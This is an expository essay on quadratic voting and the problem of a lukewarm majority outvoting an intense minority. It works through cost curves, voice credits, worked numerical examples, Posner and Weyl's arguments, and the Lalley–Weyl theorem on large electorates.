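# Quadratic voting and the indifferent majority in online ranking and community decisions

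## Majorities, minorities and strength of preference

Quadratic voting lets a person cast several votes on the same question, at a cost that rises with the square of the number cast. Economists proposed it to address an old complaint that majority rule lets a large group who hardly care about a question outvote a small group who care a great deal. Online communities have since tried it for ranking forum posts and setting priorities. Critics argue that the complaint is much weaker where voting is voluntary, because people who hardly care about a question tend not to vote on it, so an ordinary count already gives extra weight to those who care.

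The dispute starts from the one-vote rule, under which each person may cast at most one vote per item and the votes are summed. Voters can show which side they favor but not how much the outcome matters to them. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, illustrate the problem with a community deciding whether to spend tax money on a park. Ten thousand residents, including elderly people and families with young children, value the park at $100 each. Eleven thousand would rather not spend the money, but would each lose only $2 worth of satisfaction if the park were built. The park loses the vote, even though it would have produced a net gain of $978,000, since its supporters would have gained $1,000,000 in value and its opponents would have lost $22,000.

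Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, describe the one-vote rule as a form of rationing. Everyone receives one unit of influence on each decision and may not exchange it. Some opponents of the park might gladly give up their say on it for more say over a road past their house, and some supporters would accept, but the rule prevents the trade.

In a smaller example, a community of 100 people is deciding on a yes-or-no proposal, which 90 members favour and 10 oppose. A person's stake, which economists also call intensity of preference, is the amount they would gain or lose from one outcome rather than the other. Each of the 90 has a stake of 1. The 10 all have the same, larger stake, and the table shows two possibilities.

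| Stake of each minority member | Total stake of the majority | Total stake of the minority | Side with the larger total | Result if everyone votes once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90 | 120 | Minority | Majority wins, 90 to 10 |
| 5 | 90 | 50 | Majority | Majority wins, 90 to 10 |

The totals are equal when each minority member has a stake of 9. The vote is 90 to 10 whether that stake is above or below 9, so nobody can tell from the count which is the case.

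Raising the threshold for victory does not help. If the proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, the 90 still win both times, and if it needs unanimity, the 10 block it both times, even when they have less at stake in total. Posner and Weyl similarly argue that the devices states have used to restrain majorities, from supermajority rules to vetoes, give minorities either too little power or too much, because none adjusts that power to the strength of the minority's interest. The ancient practice of voting by shouting is a partial exception. In Sparta, men inside a closed house judged the loudness of each cry without seeing the assembly. Posner and Weyl point out that an intense minority could outshout a wavering majority this way, provided the minority was not too small.

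### The utilitarian outcome as a yardstick

The view that the majority ought to lose when the totals are 90 against 120 depends on a standard for judging outcomes. Writing on quadratic voting usually uses the utilitarian standard, which favors the outcome with the larger sum of stakes behind it. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) acknowledge that many other objectives are possible, including ones concerned with how gains and losses are distributed across people, and say they use the utilitarian one because economists have studied it most.

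Majority rule can depart from this yardstick because it follows the median member's preference, while the utilitarian outcome depends on the average gain. If the 100 members are ranked by how much they gain from the proposal, with losses as negative numbers, the person in the middle gains 1 in both versions of the example. The average is a loss of 0.3 per person when the minority's stake is 12 and a gain of 0.4 when it is 5.

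Researchers disagree about how often the middle preference and the average preference favour the same option. The social choice theorist Marcus Pivato has called their agreement "a mild assumption". Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, is more cautious, and derives what an observer can infer from a vote in which everybody takes part. Manski puts each person's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1 and supposes that the observer knows how well people fare under the present policy. If everyone is now at 0.5 and 90 per cent vote for a change, Manski's formula implies that average welfare after the change could lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.95. It would be near 0.45 if the 90 per cent gained almost nothing and the other 10 per cent lost everything they had. Even after a lopsided vote, an observer therefore needs further evidence of how much people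 gain or lose to tell whether the change does more good than harm.

That evidence is hard to get, which is one reason to doubt the utilitarian yardstick. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) argues that nobody can identify strength of preference from people's choices alone. If the utilities of all 10 minority members were multiplied by ten, each member would still make the same choices, but their total would rise from 50 to 500 and the utilitarian outcome would switch sides. Whoever adds up the stakes therefore has to choose a scale. Money is one option, but it treats $100 from a rich person as equal to $100 from a poor one. In their 2018 article, Lalley and Weyl instead use voice credits, an artificial currency that people can spend only on votes. They measure everyone's stake in these credits and assume that the community has distributed them in a way it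 considers fair, such as equally. This gives a workable unit, but the comparison between people then depends on the assumption that the distribution is fair.

Other critics would object even if stakes could be measured perfectly. In *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, the political scientists Kendall and Carey (1968) imagine two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four have mild preferences. The fourth, Mr Smith, is too tired for cards or a film, has heard enough music that day, and badly wants them all to just sit and talk. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists find it easy to conclude that Smith should have his way, but they themselves deny that a preference should prevail merely because it is intense.

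Kendall and Carey also quote two earlier writers who granted that majority rule looks wrong when a lukewarm majority faces an intense minority. In 1960, Henry Mayo conceded that letting a bare, lukewarm majority overrule passionate dissenters would offend common sense and fair play, but he called the case artificial and thought it would not arise, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities. In 1956, Robert Dahl thought probably no one would advocate majority rule for every situation. A reader who still believes everyone should have an equal say, whatever their stake, will see no mistake in the 90-to-10 vote that a new voting rule should correct.

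### Indifferent, mildly in favour or unsure

Writers on this subject often call the larger group an ambivalent majority, and the word covers conditions that have different consequences for the sums.

A member may be indifferent, with a stake of zero. If all 90 were indifferent, any stake among the 10, however small, would make the minority's side the utilitarian outcome, and the 90 would lose nothing. No one can predict how indifferent people would vote if they had to. Manski assumes that no one is exactly indifferent so that the result of the vote is well defined.

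A member may instead be mildly in favour, like each of the 90 in the example. Each has a stake of only 1, but their combined stake of 90 outweighs the minority's total of 50 when each minority member has a stake of 5. In that case, a voting rule that in effect treated mild supporters as indifferent would give the decision to the wrong side.

Being unsure is different again, because an unsure person may have a lot at stake. A member might think the proposal has a 55 per cent chance of benefiting them by 10 and a 45 per cent chance of harming them by 10. Their expected gain is 5.5 minus 4.5, or 1, the same as a mild supporter's. If all 90 members are in this position, and one unknown fact decides the matter for all of them alike, their true total is either a gain of 900 or a loss of 900. Both are much larger than the minority's 120. Such a community mostly lacks information, and a rule that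 weighs present strength of feeling more accurately would not supply it.

Psychologists tend to use "ambivalent" in a sense close to this last one. Siev and Petty (2024), in *Political ambivalence has a surprising relationship with support for violence*, describe ambivalent people as having mixed emotions or conflicting opinions about a candidate or position, and report that such people are generally less likely to vote. Survey answers alone do not distinguish these conditions. *The overlooked threat of democratic neutrality in the USA*, a research team's account of its own project, recalls that the team first interpreted neutral answers to questions about democracy as indifference. It later adopted the broader term "neutrality" after concluding that indifference was only one of the attitudes behind such answers. A missing vote may likewise reflect something other than indifference.

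### Who has to vote, and on what

The count of 90 to 10 presupposes that every member votes. Some countries come close to this by making voting compulsory, but most clubs and online forums let members skip any item without penalty. *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates* (2017) treats compulsory and voluntary voting as the two standard benchmarks for judging the utilitarian welfare of a new voting procedure. Manski assumes compulsory voting in his analysis. He also quotes the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who wrote in 1977 that people whose happiness an outcome affects less are "obviously less likely to bother" persuading others or voting themselves. Manski treats this as a conjecture. If Ely was right, the one-vote rule would rarely produce a count of 90 to 10 in a community with optional voting, since many of the 90 would not vote. But the people who stay away may include some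 who are unsure and have large stakes, and their absence would not bring the count closer to the sum of stakes.

The kind of decision also matters. The community of 100 faces a single yes-or-no question, and the result binds everyone, including those who did not vote. A single vote total decides the result, so an extra vote changes it only when the two sides are nearly tied.

On a forum that ranks posts, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the running score, usually called karma, helps determine what other readers see first. A user's karma is the total that their contributions have earned. An extra vote nearly always moves the score a little. Unlike a taxpayer, who is bound by a decision to build a park, a reader who dislikes a highly ranked post can scroll past it. Each person also sees only a few of the items, so someone who didn't vote on a post may have read it and been indifferent,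 or may never have seen it but would have cared a great deal.

Most of the formal theory concerns choices that bind a whole group. The 2014 paper by Lalley and Weyl deals with two alternatives. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) considers a group that must choose one of several alternatives and whose members can express any strength of support for or opposition to each. Ranking hundreds of posts, most of which any given voter has not read, differs considerably from both models, so a result proved for either model needs a separate argument before it applies to such a ranking.

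### Where quadratic voting came from

Quadratic voting grew out of attempts to get people to say honestly what shared goods are worth to them. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace the idea to William Vickrey, who showed in 1961 that bidders in a sealed auction have reason to state their true valuation if the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Other economists then looked for payments that would have a similar effect on decisions about public goods, such as parks. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed quadratic charges for this purpose in 1977, and Lalley and Weyl know of no earlier proposal to use them for collective decisions. In 1980 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a version that used points instead of money. Each citizen divides a fixed stock of points among several public goods,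 and moves the planned quantity of each good by the square root of the points spent on it. Both proposals concern quantities that can vary smoothly, and Lalley and Weyl note that voters rarely choose those directly. In 2012 Weyl applied the idea to choices between two alternatives and conjectured that it would lead to efficient decisions in large groups; Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently suggested a similar scheme. Weyl then worked on a proof with Steven Lalley, a statistician. Their 2014 paper shows that, in a model where voters know their own stakes and buy votes with money, the expected loss compared with the utilitarian outcome shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. The 2018 article restates the scheme using voice credits, for communities that make many yes-or-no decisions over time.

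## How quadratic voting works and why the cost is squared

In the original form of quadratic voting, people buy votes with money. One vote costs $1, two cost $4, three cost $9, and the side with more votes wins. In *Quadratic Voting: A Pre-Primer*, the economist Steve Landsburg uses the example of a neighborhood deciding whether to put up a street light. Suppose a vote is worth $8 to one resident. The first vote costs $1, the second adds $3 to the bill, the third $5 and the fourth $7. A fifth would add $9, which is more than it is worth, so the resident stops at four. Someone who values a vote at $24 buys twelve, because the twelfth adds $23 and the thirteenth would add $25. That person values a vote three times as much as the first resident and buys three times as many.

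A vote benefits its buyer only if it is pivotal, meaning it changes the outcome. A resident who would gain $800 from the street light, and who thinks each vote has a 1 in 100 chance of being pivotal, should value a vote at $8.

Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, put this in general terms. If B is the voter's stake and P the chance that one vote is pivotal, V votes bring an expected gain of PBV and cost V². The voter wants to make PBV − V² as large as possible. Each small addition to V raises the expected gain at the rate PB and raises the cost at the rate 2V, so it pays to keep buying until the two rates are equal:

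2V = PB, so V = PB/2

Economists call this the first-order condition. With PB at $8, the resident buys four votes, paying $16 for influence worth $32. Someone with twice the stake buys twice as many votes and pays four times as much.

In a large electorate these amounts become tiny. Kaplow and Kominers consider a voter with a stake of $10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of being pivotal. One vote is then worth a cent to that voter, who does best to buy 0.005 of a vote for one four-hundredth of a cent. A voter with ten times that stake buys 0.05 of a vote for a quarter of a cent. Kaplow and Kominers doubt that real people would buy such small fractions. They expect many to round up to about one vote for a dollar, which would bring the result close to that of the one-vote rule.

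If people follow the formula, the community of 100 gets the utilitarian outcome in both versions of the earlier example. Each of the 90 has a stake of 1 and buys P/2 votes, for a total of 45P. When each of the 10 has a stake of 12, they buy 60P votes between them and win. When each has a stake of 5, they buy 25P and lose. Votes are proportional to stakes, so the side with the larger total stake has more votes.

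This reasoning assumes that everyone has the same estimate of P. If the 90 thought a vote was 50% more likely to be pivotal than the 10 did, they would buy 67.5P votes and defeat the minority with the stake of 12. The reasoning also assumes that voters treat P as unaffected by their own purchases. This cannot hold for every purchase, because if each vote added a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the matter, buying more than 100 votes would give a chance above 100%. *Quadratic Payments with constrained probabilities*, a 2021 paper that builds on an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, therefore treats a constant gain per vote as a special case. Lalley and Weyl call the assumption of a fixed P "price-taking", by analogy with shoppers who ignore their own effect on market prices. Their 2014 paper shows that it is never exactly right but is nearly right for most voters in a large population.

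The money goes back to the voters. In a 2015 working paper, Lalley and Weyl suggest paying each voter the average of what everybody else spent. A voter's refund doesn't depend on their own purchases, so it doesn't change how many votes they should buy. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* with three voters who pay 46, 141 and 51. Their refunds are 96, 48.5 and 93.5, which leaves the voter who paid the most 92.5 worse off and the other two 50 and 42.5 better off.

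### What other prices would do

If every vote costs $3, someone who values a vote at $2 buys none, while someone who values it at $4 wants as many as they can get, despite caring only twice as much. The buying eventually stops because P, the chance that one more vote will decide the result, falls as people hold more votes. The value of a vote falls with it, until only the person with the largest stake still finds one worth $3. Lalley and Weyl conclude that a price close to flat makes the voter who cares most a dictator. They think this fits the common objection to buying and selling votes, which is that the most determined special interest would take over.

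A cubic cost has the opposite fault. If V votes cost V³, the cost rises at the rate 3V², and the voter stops when 3V² = PB. The number of votes is then the square root of PB/3, so a person needs four times the stake to buy twice the votes. For any cost V^a with a greater than 1, the same steps give

V = (PB/a)^(1/(a − 1))

When a is 1.1, the outer exponent is 10, so a person with double the stake buys 1,024 times as many votes. When a is 20, 0.9 votes cost 12 cents, 1.1 votes cost $6.73 and two votes cost over a million dollars. People with very different stakes would all buy about one vote, so the rule would work almost like one person, one vote.

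The next table applies four cost curves to the community of 100. It counts the votes each majority member buys as one unit, so the majority's total is always 90 units.

| Cost of V votes | Effect of a stake four times as large | Minority's total if each has a stake of 12 | Minority's total if each has a stake of 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V^1.5 | 16 times the votes | 1,440 | 250 | Minority both times |
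| V² | 4 times the votes | 120 | 50 | Minority at 12, majority at 5 |
| V³ | Twice the votes | 35 | 22 | Majority both times |
| Extremely steep | About the same number | 10 | 10 | Majority both times |

Only the squared cost picks the side with the larger total stake in both cases. Other curves would get some cases right by luck, but Lalley and Weyl prove that none gets all of them right. They argue that under any other curve, multiplying a voter's stake doesn't always multiply their votes by the same number, so the side with the smaller total stake can win in some communities. With a cubic cost, for instance, 10 people with a stake of 4 each have a total stake of 40, against 30 for a group of 30 people with a stake of 1 each. The 10 buy two units of votes each and the 30 buy one each, so the smaller group loses 20 to 30.

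The proof works for any fixed multiple of the square. If the organizers charged 10V² instead of V², then for a given P everyone would buy a tenth as many votes, and the same side would win.

The squared cost also reflects the harm voters do to one another. Tideman and Plassmann trace quadratic voting and its predecessors to the principle that a process is efficient only if people bear the marginal cost of their actions. Here that cost is the loss to others when one person's votes overturn what they would have chosen. Suppose influence is measured in dollars of stake, and every possible whole-dollar margin among the other voters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. Someone who adds $10 of influence overturns any opposing margin of less than $10, which has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring. The others then lose about $5 on average, so the expected harm is 5 cents. If the person adds $20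 instead, the chance is about 2 per cent and the average loss is about $10, so the expected harm is 20 cents. Doubling the influence doubles both the chance of overturning the result and the average loss, so the expected harm quadruples. Vickrey's approach would charge voters for this harm directly, and Lalley and Weyl describe quadratic voting as what that approach becomes in a very large population.

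### Credits instead of money

Selling votes for money favors the rich. Squaring the price reduces their advantage but does not remove it. A person who spends $10,000 gets only 100 votes, the same total as 100 people who spend $1 each. Voice credits remove the advantage because everyone starts with the same number and nobody can buy more.

Credits also change what a voter has to decide. If the credits expire at the end of the ballot, the voter can only weigh the items against each other, whereas a voter paying with money weighs each vote against everything else the money could buy.

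Suppose a voter has C credits to divide among several yes-or-no items, and each vote is equally likely to be pivotal on all of them. Casting slightly more votes on item i brings a benefit at the rate PBᵢ, where Bᵢ is the stake on that item, and uses up credits at the rate 2Vᵢ. The benefit per credit is therefore PBᵢ/2Vᵢ. If this is higher on one item than on another, the voter gains by moving credits across. The best ballot makes it equal everywhere, which means that votes are proportional to stakes. The squares of the votes must also add up to C, and this fixes their size:

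Vᵢ = √C × Bᵢ / √(B₁² + B₂² + … + Bₙ²)

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) derive this formula for a budget of one credit, using a model that Weyl suggested.

Suppose a voter has 100 credits and stakes of 3, 4 and 0 on three items. The squared stakes add up to 25. The square root of 100 is 10 and the square root of 25 is 5, so the voter should cast 10 × 3/5 = 6 votes on the first item, 10 × 4/5 = 8 on the second and none on the third. This costs 36 + 64 = 100 credits.

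The expected gain from this ballot is 6 × 3P + 8 × 4P = 50P. Ten votes on the second item alone would bring only 40P. Splitting the credits evenly between the first two items gives about 7.07 votes on each and brings 49.5P, 1 per cent below the maximum. A voter therefore loses a lot by neglecting an important item, but very little by misjudging the exact ratio between two that matter about equally.

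If another voter's stakes are ten times larger, at 30, 40 and 0, the square root of the summed squares also rises tenfold, from 5 to 50, and the best ballot is still 6, 8 and 0. The two ballots show that both voters care a third more about the second item than about the first, but not that one voter has ten times as much at stake. A third voter, with a stake of 1 on the first item and nothing on the others, would cast all 10 votes on it and outvote the person with a stake of 30.

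The total of such votes can therefore differ from the total of stakes. Casella and Sanchez give two conditions under which the two totals agree. The first is that the square root of the summed squares of a person's stakes is similar for everyone, which might happen if the ballot had many items. The second is that the community decides to measure welfare in stakes already scaled this way, so that a person with stakes of 30 and 40 counts for no more than a person with stakes of 3 and 4. The second condition is a choice about how to compare people, like the fair distribution of credits that Lalley and Weyl assume.

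The same scaling is useful in opinion surveys. In *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Understanding Survey Response*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2019) study people who overstate their views to influence policy or to look loyal to a party. On an ordinary agree-disagree scale, these people can give extreme answers to every question. In the paper's model, when a respondent considers all the issues equally important and has too few credits for the answers they want to give, their best response is to shrink every answer by the same proportion until the total fits, so exaggerating everything equally has no effect. A respondent who follows the party line on one issue and answers honestly on another still distorts the result, because shrinking both answers leaves their ratio unchanged.

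Some versions, including the one in the 2018 article by Lalley and Weyl, let people save credits for later decisions. Credits then behave more like money on any single question. A voter who finds this year's questions dull can save most of their credits, and the formula V = PB/2 applies again, with B measured in credits. But everyone has the same total across all decisions, so a person who cares intensely about public affairs in general gets no more influence than one who cares mildly.

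Researchers have studied the credit version less than the money version. Casella and Sanchez noted that nobody had worked out how voters would respond to one another across several elections. Their own model assumes that P is constant. They acknowledge that it generally would not be, but suspect the differences may be too subtle for voters to notice. When P does differ between items, votes should be proportional to P times the stake. If a vote on the first item in the example were twice as likely to be pivotal as a vote on the second, the best ballot would change from 6 and 8 to about 8.3 and 5.5, with more votes going to the item the voter cared about less because it was closer.

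Georgescu and colleagues formally define the fixed-budget rule. They also argue that results for the money version apply to it in large groups, because each person would spend so little that any budget would be enough. That argument seems inconsistent with their own definition, in which unspent credits are worth nothing. Under that definition, a voter who can influence any item they care about has no reason to hold credits back, however large the group.

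### Votes against an item

The square of a negative number is positive, so votes against an item can cost the same as votes for it. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, a voter casts 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for the last, at a cost of 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. In the credit formula, a voter who would lose from an item has a negative stake in it, so stakes of 3 and −4 produce 6 votes for the first item and 8 against the second. Cavaillé and coauthors later ran a survey experiment in which respondents bought "favor" and "oppose" votes from a fixed budget.

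On a single yes-or-no question, a negative vote is the same as a vote for the other side. When several options compete, voters can also help a favorite by voting against its rivals. A voter who spends 100 credits on option X puts it 10 votes further ahead of option Y. Spending 50 credits for X and 50 against Y widens the gap by about 14 votes, because each additional vote on the same option costs more credits than the last.

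Squaring the cost can help people with fewer credits in systems that distribute them unequally. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum*, a 2023 paper, compares quadratic pricing with a price of one token per vote. The larger holder can always win at one token per vote, but may lose under quadratic pricing by putting every token on one proposal. If one person spends 100 tokens on X, X gets 10 votes. An opponent with 60 tokens can spend 30 against X and 30 for Y, which leaves X with about 4.5 votes and Y with 5.5. The larger holder could still win this two-way contest by spending 50 tokens for X and 50 against Y.

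### Whole votes and the cheaper scale

The formulas let people buy any fraction of a vote, and Landsburg would sell a tenth of a vote for a penny, but many ballots allow only whole votes. RadicalxChange's *The Handbook for Radical Local Democracy*, a guide from an organization that promotes quadratic voting, describes a ballot with 10 credits and 10 issues. A voter can cast one vote on every issue. Casting two votes on one issue costs four credits, which leaves six for single votes on other issues. Casting three costs nine credits, which leaves one for a single vote on another issue.

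Requiring people to buy whole votes can make a mildly interested majority lose. Suppose a vote is worth 90 cents to each of 90 people and $4.50, five times as much, to each of the other 10. If people can buy fractions of a vote, the majority wins by 40.5 votes to 22.5. If the smallest purchase is one vote for $1, none of the 90 buys one, each of the 10 buys two, and the minority wins 20 to 0 even though it has less at stake in total.

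Larger credit budgets reduce the problem by making the steps between votes finer. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022) reports an experiment that compared people's answers in quadratic surveys with their later donations. Answers matched donations better with medium or large credit budgets than with small ones.

Another version of the rule charges one credit for the first vote on an item, two for the second, three for the third and so on. In total, n votes cost 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 credits, which is the nth triangular number.

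| Votes on one item | Total cost at a flat price | Total cost if the nth vote costs n | Total cost under the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

For large numbers of votes, the triangular cost is close to half the square of the number of votes, and halving all prices does not change who wins. The price of each additional vote rises by one credit instead of two, so the number of votes a person has reason to buy is still proportional to how much they value each one. Someone who values a vote at 8 credits would buy up to 8 votes, and someone who values it at 24 would buy up to 24.

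With a fixed budget, however, the two scales can produce different ballots. Under the triangular cost, the voter with 100 credits and stakes of 3 and 4 would ideally cast about 8 and 11 votes, but those would cost 36 + 66 = 102 credits. The best ballot in whole votes within the budget is 9 and 10, at 45 + 55 = 100 credits, which makes the two stakes look more alike than they are.

### Cumulative voting

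Cumulative voting, an older system, also gives each voter a stock of votes to spread over several items or put on one, but every vote costs the same. A voter with 100 votes and stakes of 3 and 4 gains 3P from each vote on the first item and 4P from each vote on the second, so the best ballot puts all 100 on the second. The best ballot would be the same if the stakes were 3.9 and 4, or 0.1 and 4, so it shows only which item matters most to the voter.

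Casella and Sanchez discuss a related system, storable votes, in which voters cast one regular vote on every proposal and have extra votes to place where they like. They report that in a large electorate the best strategy is again to put all the extra votes on one proposal.

Because the cost is squared, voters get more votes in total when they spread their credits over more items. A voter with 100 credits gets 10 votes by putting them all on one item, 20 by dividing them equally among four items, and 100 by casting one vote on each of a hundred items. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) places quadratic voting between cumulative voting and approval voting, in which people can support as many options as they like without reducing their support for any other.

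Actual voters may not respond to the two prices as differently as the theory predicts. Crowd Dynamics Lab ran a further experiment to test whether the benefits of its quadratic surveys came from the squared cost or from the limited budget. Preliminary results showed no significant difference between quadratic surveys and surveys with a flat price per vote and a limited budget. One possible reason is that people spread their votes even at a flat price, instead of concentrating them on their top item.

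Casella and Sanchez found that people tended to concentrate their votes even when this reduced their total voting weight. They gave Californians a simplified quadratic ballot on four proposals. Respondents could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. These are close to the weights that four credits would give under the exact rule, which are 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2. Voting on one proposal instead of all four therefore cut a person's total weight from 4 to 2. Given respondents' reported priorities, the single vote was in theory the best choice for 24 per cent of them, but 40 per cent chose it.

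## The case that quadratic voting protects an intense minority

The fullest political argument for quadratic voting comes from Posner and Weyl, who want governments to use it for referendums and perhaps for electing representatives. They accept that majorities should usually win, but they argue that when majorities keep outvoting people with more at stake, everyone can end up worse off, even if no group loses every time. Suppose each project in a series gives two groups 100 each and takes 300 from a third, and the groups take turns losing. Every project passes by two groups to one, but after three projects each group has gained 200 and lost 300.

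A majority can also vote to take the vote away from others. Posner and Weyl expect quadratic voting to prevent this, because the people about to lose their vote would usually care far more than those who would gain, and so would buy more votes. It would not help people who are already excluded. Posner and Weyl concede that it would have been useless against the segregation laws of the American South, where Black citizens could not vote.

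Posner and Weyl also argue that the one-vote rule leads campaigns to spend heavily on people who hardly care, because a little advertising may sway them and each has a full vote. Under quadratic voting, those people would buy very few votes even if the advertising worked. Posner and Weyl therefore expect campaigns to turn to more committed voters, who they think may be more open to reasoned argument.

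### Supermajorities, courts and vote trading

Supermajority rules give minorities too little power or too much, and they protect people only against change. In the 1940s and 1950s, Southern senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority of the US Senate block a bill, to defeat civil rights laws that most of the public supported. The rule helped white Southerners, an intense minority, at the expense of Black Americans, who needed the law to change.

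A simple vote could produce the utilitarian outcome with the right threshold. In the community of 100, where each supporter has a stake of 1, the proposal should need more than 92.3 per cent of the vote if each opponent has a stake of 12, but only 83.3 per cent if each has a stake of 5. The 90 supporters would lose the first vote and win the second. Casella and Sanchez cite a 2002 result by John Ledyard and Thomas Palfrey that a well-chosen threshold can maximize welfare in very large electorates. But whoever sets the threshold must already know how preferences are distributed, which quadratic voting does not require.

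Courts face a similar lack of information. Many disputed laws help a large group and burden a small one, such as police stop-and-search powers or stricter visa rules. A judge deciding whether the burden is excessive cannot reliably find out how much each side cares. Posner and Weyl add that judges tend to favor the interests of the governments that appointed them, so a minority gets protection mainly if its allies held power a generation earlier. Posner and Weyl would still keep courts to enforce voting rules.

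Government agencies sometimes try to measure strength of preference directly, for example by estimating what people would pay for cleaner air. This can give proper weight to a small group of people with asthma. When no market price exists, however, agencies often have to rely on surveys, where people lose nothing by exaggerating.

Legislators already trade votes. Posner and Weyl credit such deals with helping to pass the New Deal and civil rights laws, but also describe the waste involved. In 2008, for example, the House of Representatives at first blocked a rescue plan for the financial system. It passed after leaders added favors for film producers, racetracks and makers of toy wooden arrows, among others. Casella and Sanchez summarize theoretical work that also finds problems with vote trading. People who swap votes ignore the effect on everyone else, and a series of swaps can fail to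 reach an option that a majority prefers to every alternative. An open market in ordinary votes can leave a large electorate worse off than a ban on trading.

### The community of 100 when everyone votes

Suppose that one unit of stake in the community of 100 is worth $100, and that everyone thinks a vote has a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the outcome. Each of the 90 supporters then values a vote at $2 and buys one. Each of the 10 opponents buys 12 votes if their stake is $1,200 and five if it is $500. The organizers return the money in equal shares, as Posner and Weyl propose.

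| | Minority stake of $1,200 each | Minority stake of $500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the proposal | 90 | 90 |
| Votes against | 120 | 50 |
| Winner | Minority | Majority |
| Each majority member pays | $1 | $1 |
| Each minority member pays | $144 | $25 |
| Everyone gets back | $15.30 | $3.40 |
| Each majority member, compared with the one-vote rule | $85.70 worse off | $2.40 better off |
| Each minority member, compared with the one-vote rule | $1,071.30 better off | $21.60 worse off |

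The minority wins only if each member's stake is above $900, the point at which its total overtakes the majority's. A member with a stake of $500 has no reason to exaggerate alone. Buying nine votes instead of five would cost another $56 and raise the chance of winning by 8 percentage points, which is worth only $40. If all 10 agreed to buy slightly more than nine votes each, they would win and each pay well below $500, so the result depends on preventing collusion.

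When the minority wins, each of the 90 is $85.70 worse off than under the one-vote rule, even after the refund. Posner and Weyl describe people with weak preferences as fully compensated when they lose, because their refund exceeds what they spent on votes, but it does not make up for losing the decision. The community gains $3,000 overall, so the argument for quadratic voting depends on adding up gains and losses across people, or on expecting everyone to be in the intense minority sometimes.

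Posner and Weyl's main real example is Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California with 52 per cent of the vote. They guess that each same-sex couple would have paid $100,000 for the right to marry, and that single LGBT voters would have paid $20,000 each to keep the option. By their calculation, this comes to $57 billion. Among everyone else, the ban's supporters outnumbered its opponents by 3.04 million. To match the $57 billion, the ban would have had to be worth $18,750 to each person in that surplus, almost a third of the state's median household income.

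The calculation overstates the number of same-sex couples because it multiplies their share of households by California's population. Leaving the couples out would still put the break-even value at $10,000 per supporter, so this error doesn't change the conclusion. However, the conclusion depends on guesses about what people would have paid.

Posner and Weyl then suppose that the extra supporters, 8 per cent of the population, valued the ban at $6,000 each, while LGBT voters, 4 per cent of the population, valued its defeat at $20,000 each. If each vote had a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the supporters would buy three votes each and the opponents ten. That would give 24 votes for the ban and 40 against for every 100 residents.

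### What Lalley and Weyl prove about large populations

These examples assume that everyone has the same estimate of the chance of being pivotal, an assumption that Posner and Weyl acknowledge can fail in a small group. Suppose that one member has an extreme stake and the others assume that everyone is moderate. If that member cares more than all the others combined, he or she will think a tie less likely than the others do, buy too few votes and perhaps lose. If that member cares less than the others combined, the others may expect to win easily, buy too few votes and lose. Posner and Weyl report that in simulations, groups of a few dozen almost always reached the efficient result.

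Lalley and Weyl have a proof for large groups. In their model, N people choose between two options. Each person's stake is an independent draw from the same bounded distribution. Everyone knows the distribution and their own stake, but not anyone else's. People care only about their own gain from the outcome minus what they pay. In equilibrium, nobody could do better by buying a different number of votes, given how the others behave.

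In the model, everyone with a stake takes part, even if the stake is very small, because people can buy any fraction of a vote and going to the polls takes no effort.

Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that always picked the side with the larger total stake would score 0, and a coin toss would score one half. They prove that under quadratic voting the expected score approaches 0 as the number of voters grows, in every equilibrium where people with the same stake buy the same number of votes. Suppose about one person in ten has a stake close to 12 against a proposal and the rest have stakes close to 1 in favor. As the population grows, the minority becomes almost certain to win, but if the stakes against are close to 5 instead, the majority does.

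When the average stake is zero, meaning the two sides are expected to balance, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their stakes. The number each person buys falls with the fourth root of the population, so with 16 times as many voters, each buys half as many votes.

When one side has more at stake on average, its equilibrium lead stays about the same however many people vote. Suppose the largest stake on the weaker side is $100. If the stronger side led by only five votes, someone with that stake could overturn the result for a little over $25, and many others on the weaker side would also find this worthwhile. The lead therefore has to be about ten votes, which would cost about $100 to overturn. Because the lead is so small, each member of the stronger side in a large population buys only a tiny fraction of a vote.

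If nobody could ever overturn the lead, however, the stronger side would have no reason to buy votes, so a small risk has to remain. It comes from what Lalley and Weyl call extremists, people at the very end of the range of stakes who find it just worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result. When the population contains one, the side with the smaller total stake can win. The probability is roughly proportional to 1/N, so a population ten times as large has about a tenth of the risk.

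The theorem supports a narrower claim than Posner and Weyl's statement that quadratic voting "guarantees" the outcome with the highest welfare. Lalley and Weyl prove the theorem for a model in which the outcome changes gradually around a tie, as it might if a close result could lead to a recount. They note that the theorem has no direct implications for a model with a sharp cutoff. They also assume that voters' stakes are drawn separately, which excludes the unsure majority described earlier, whose members would all gain or all lose depending on one unknown fact.

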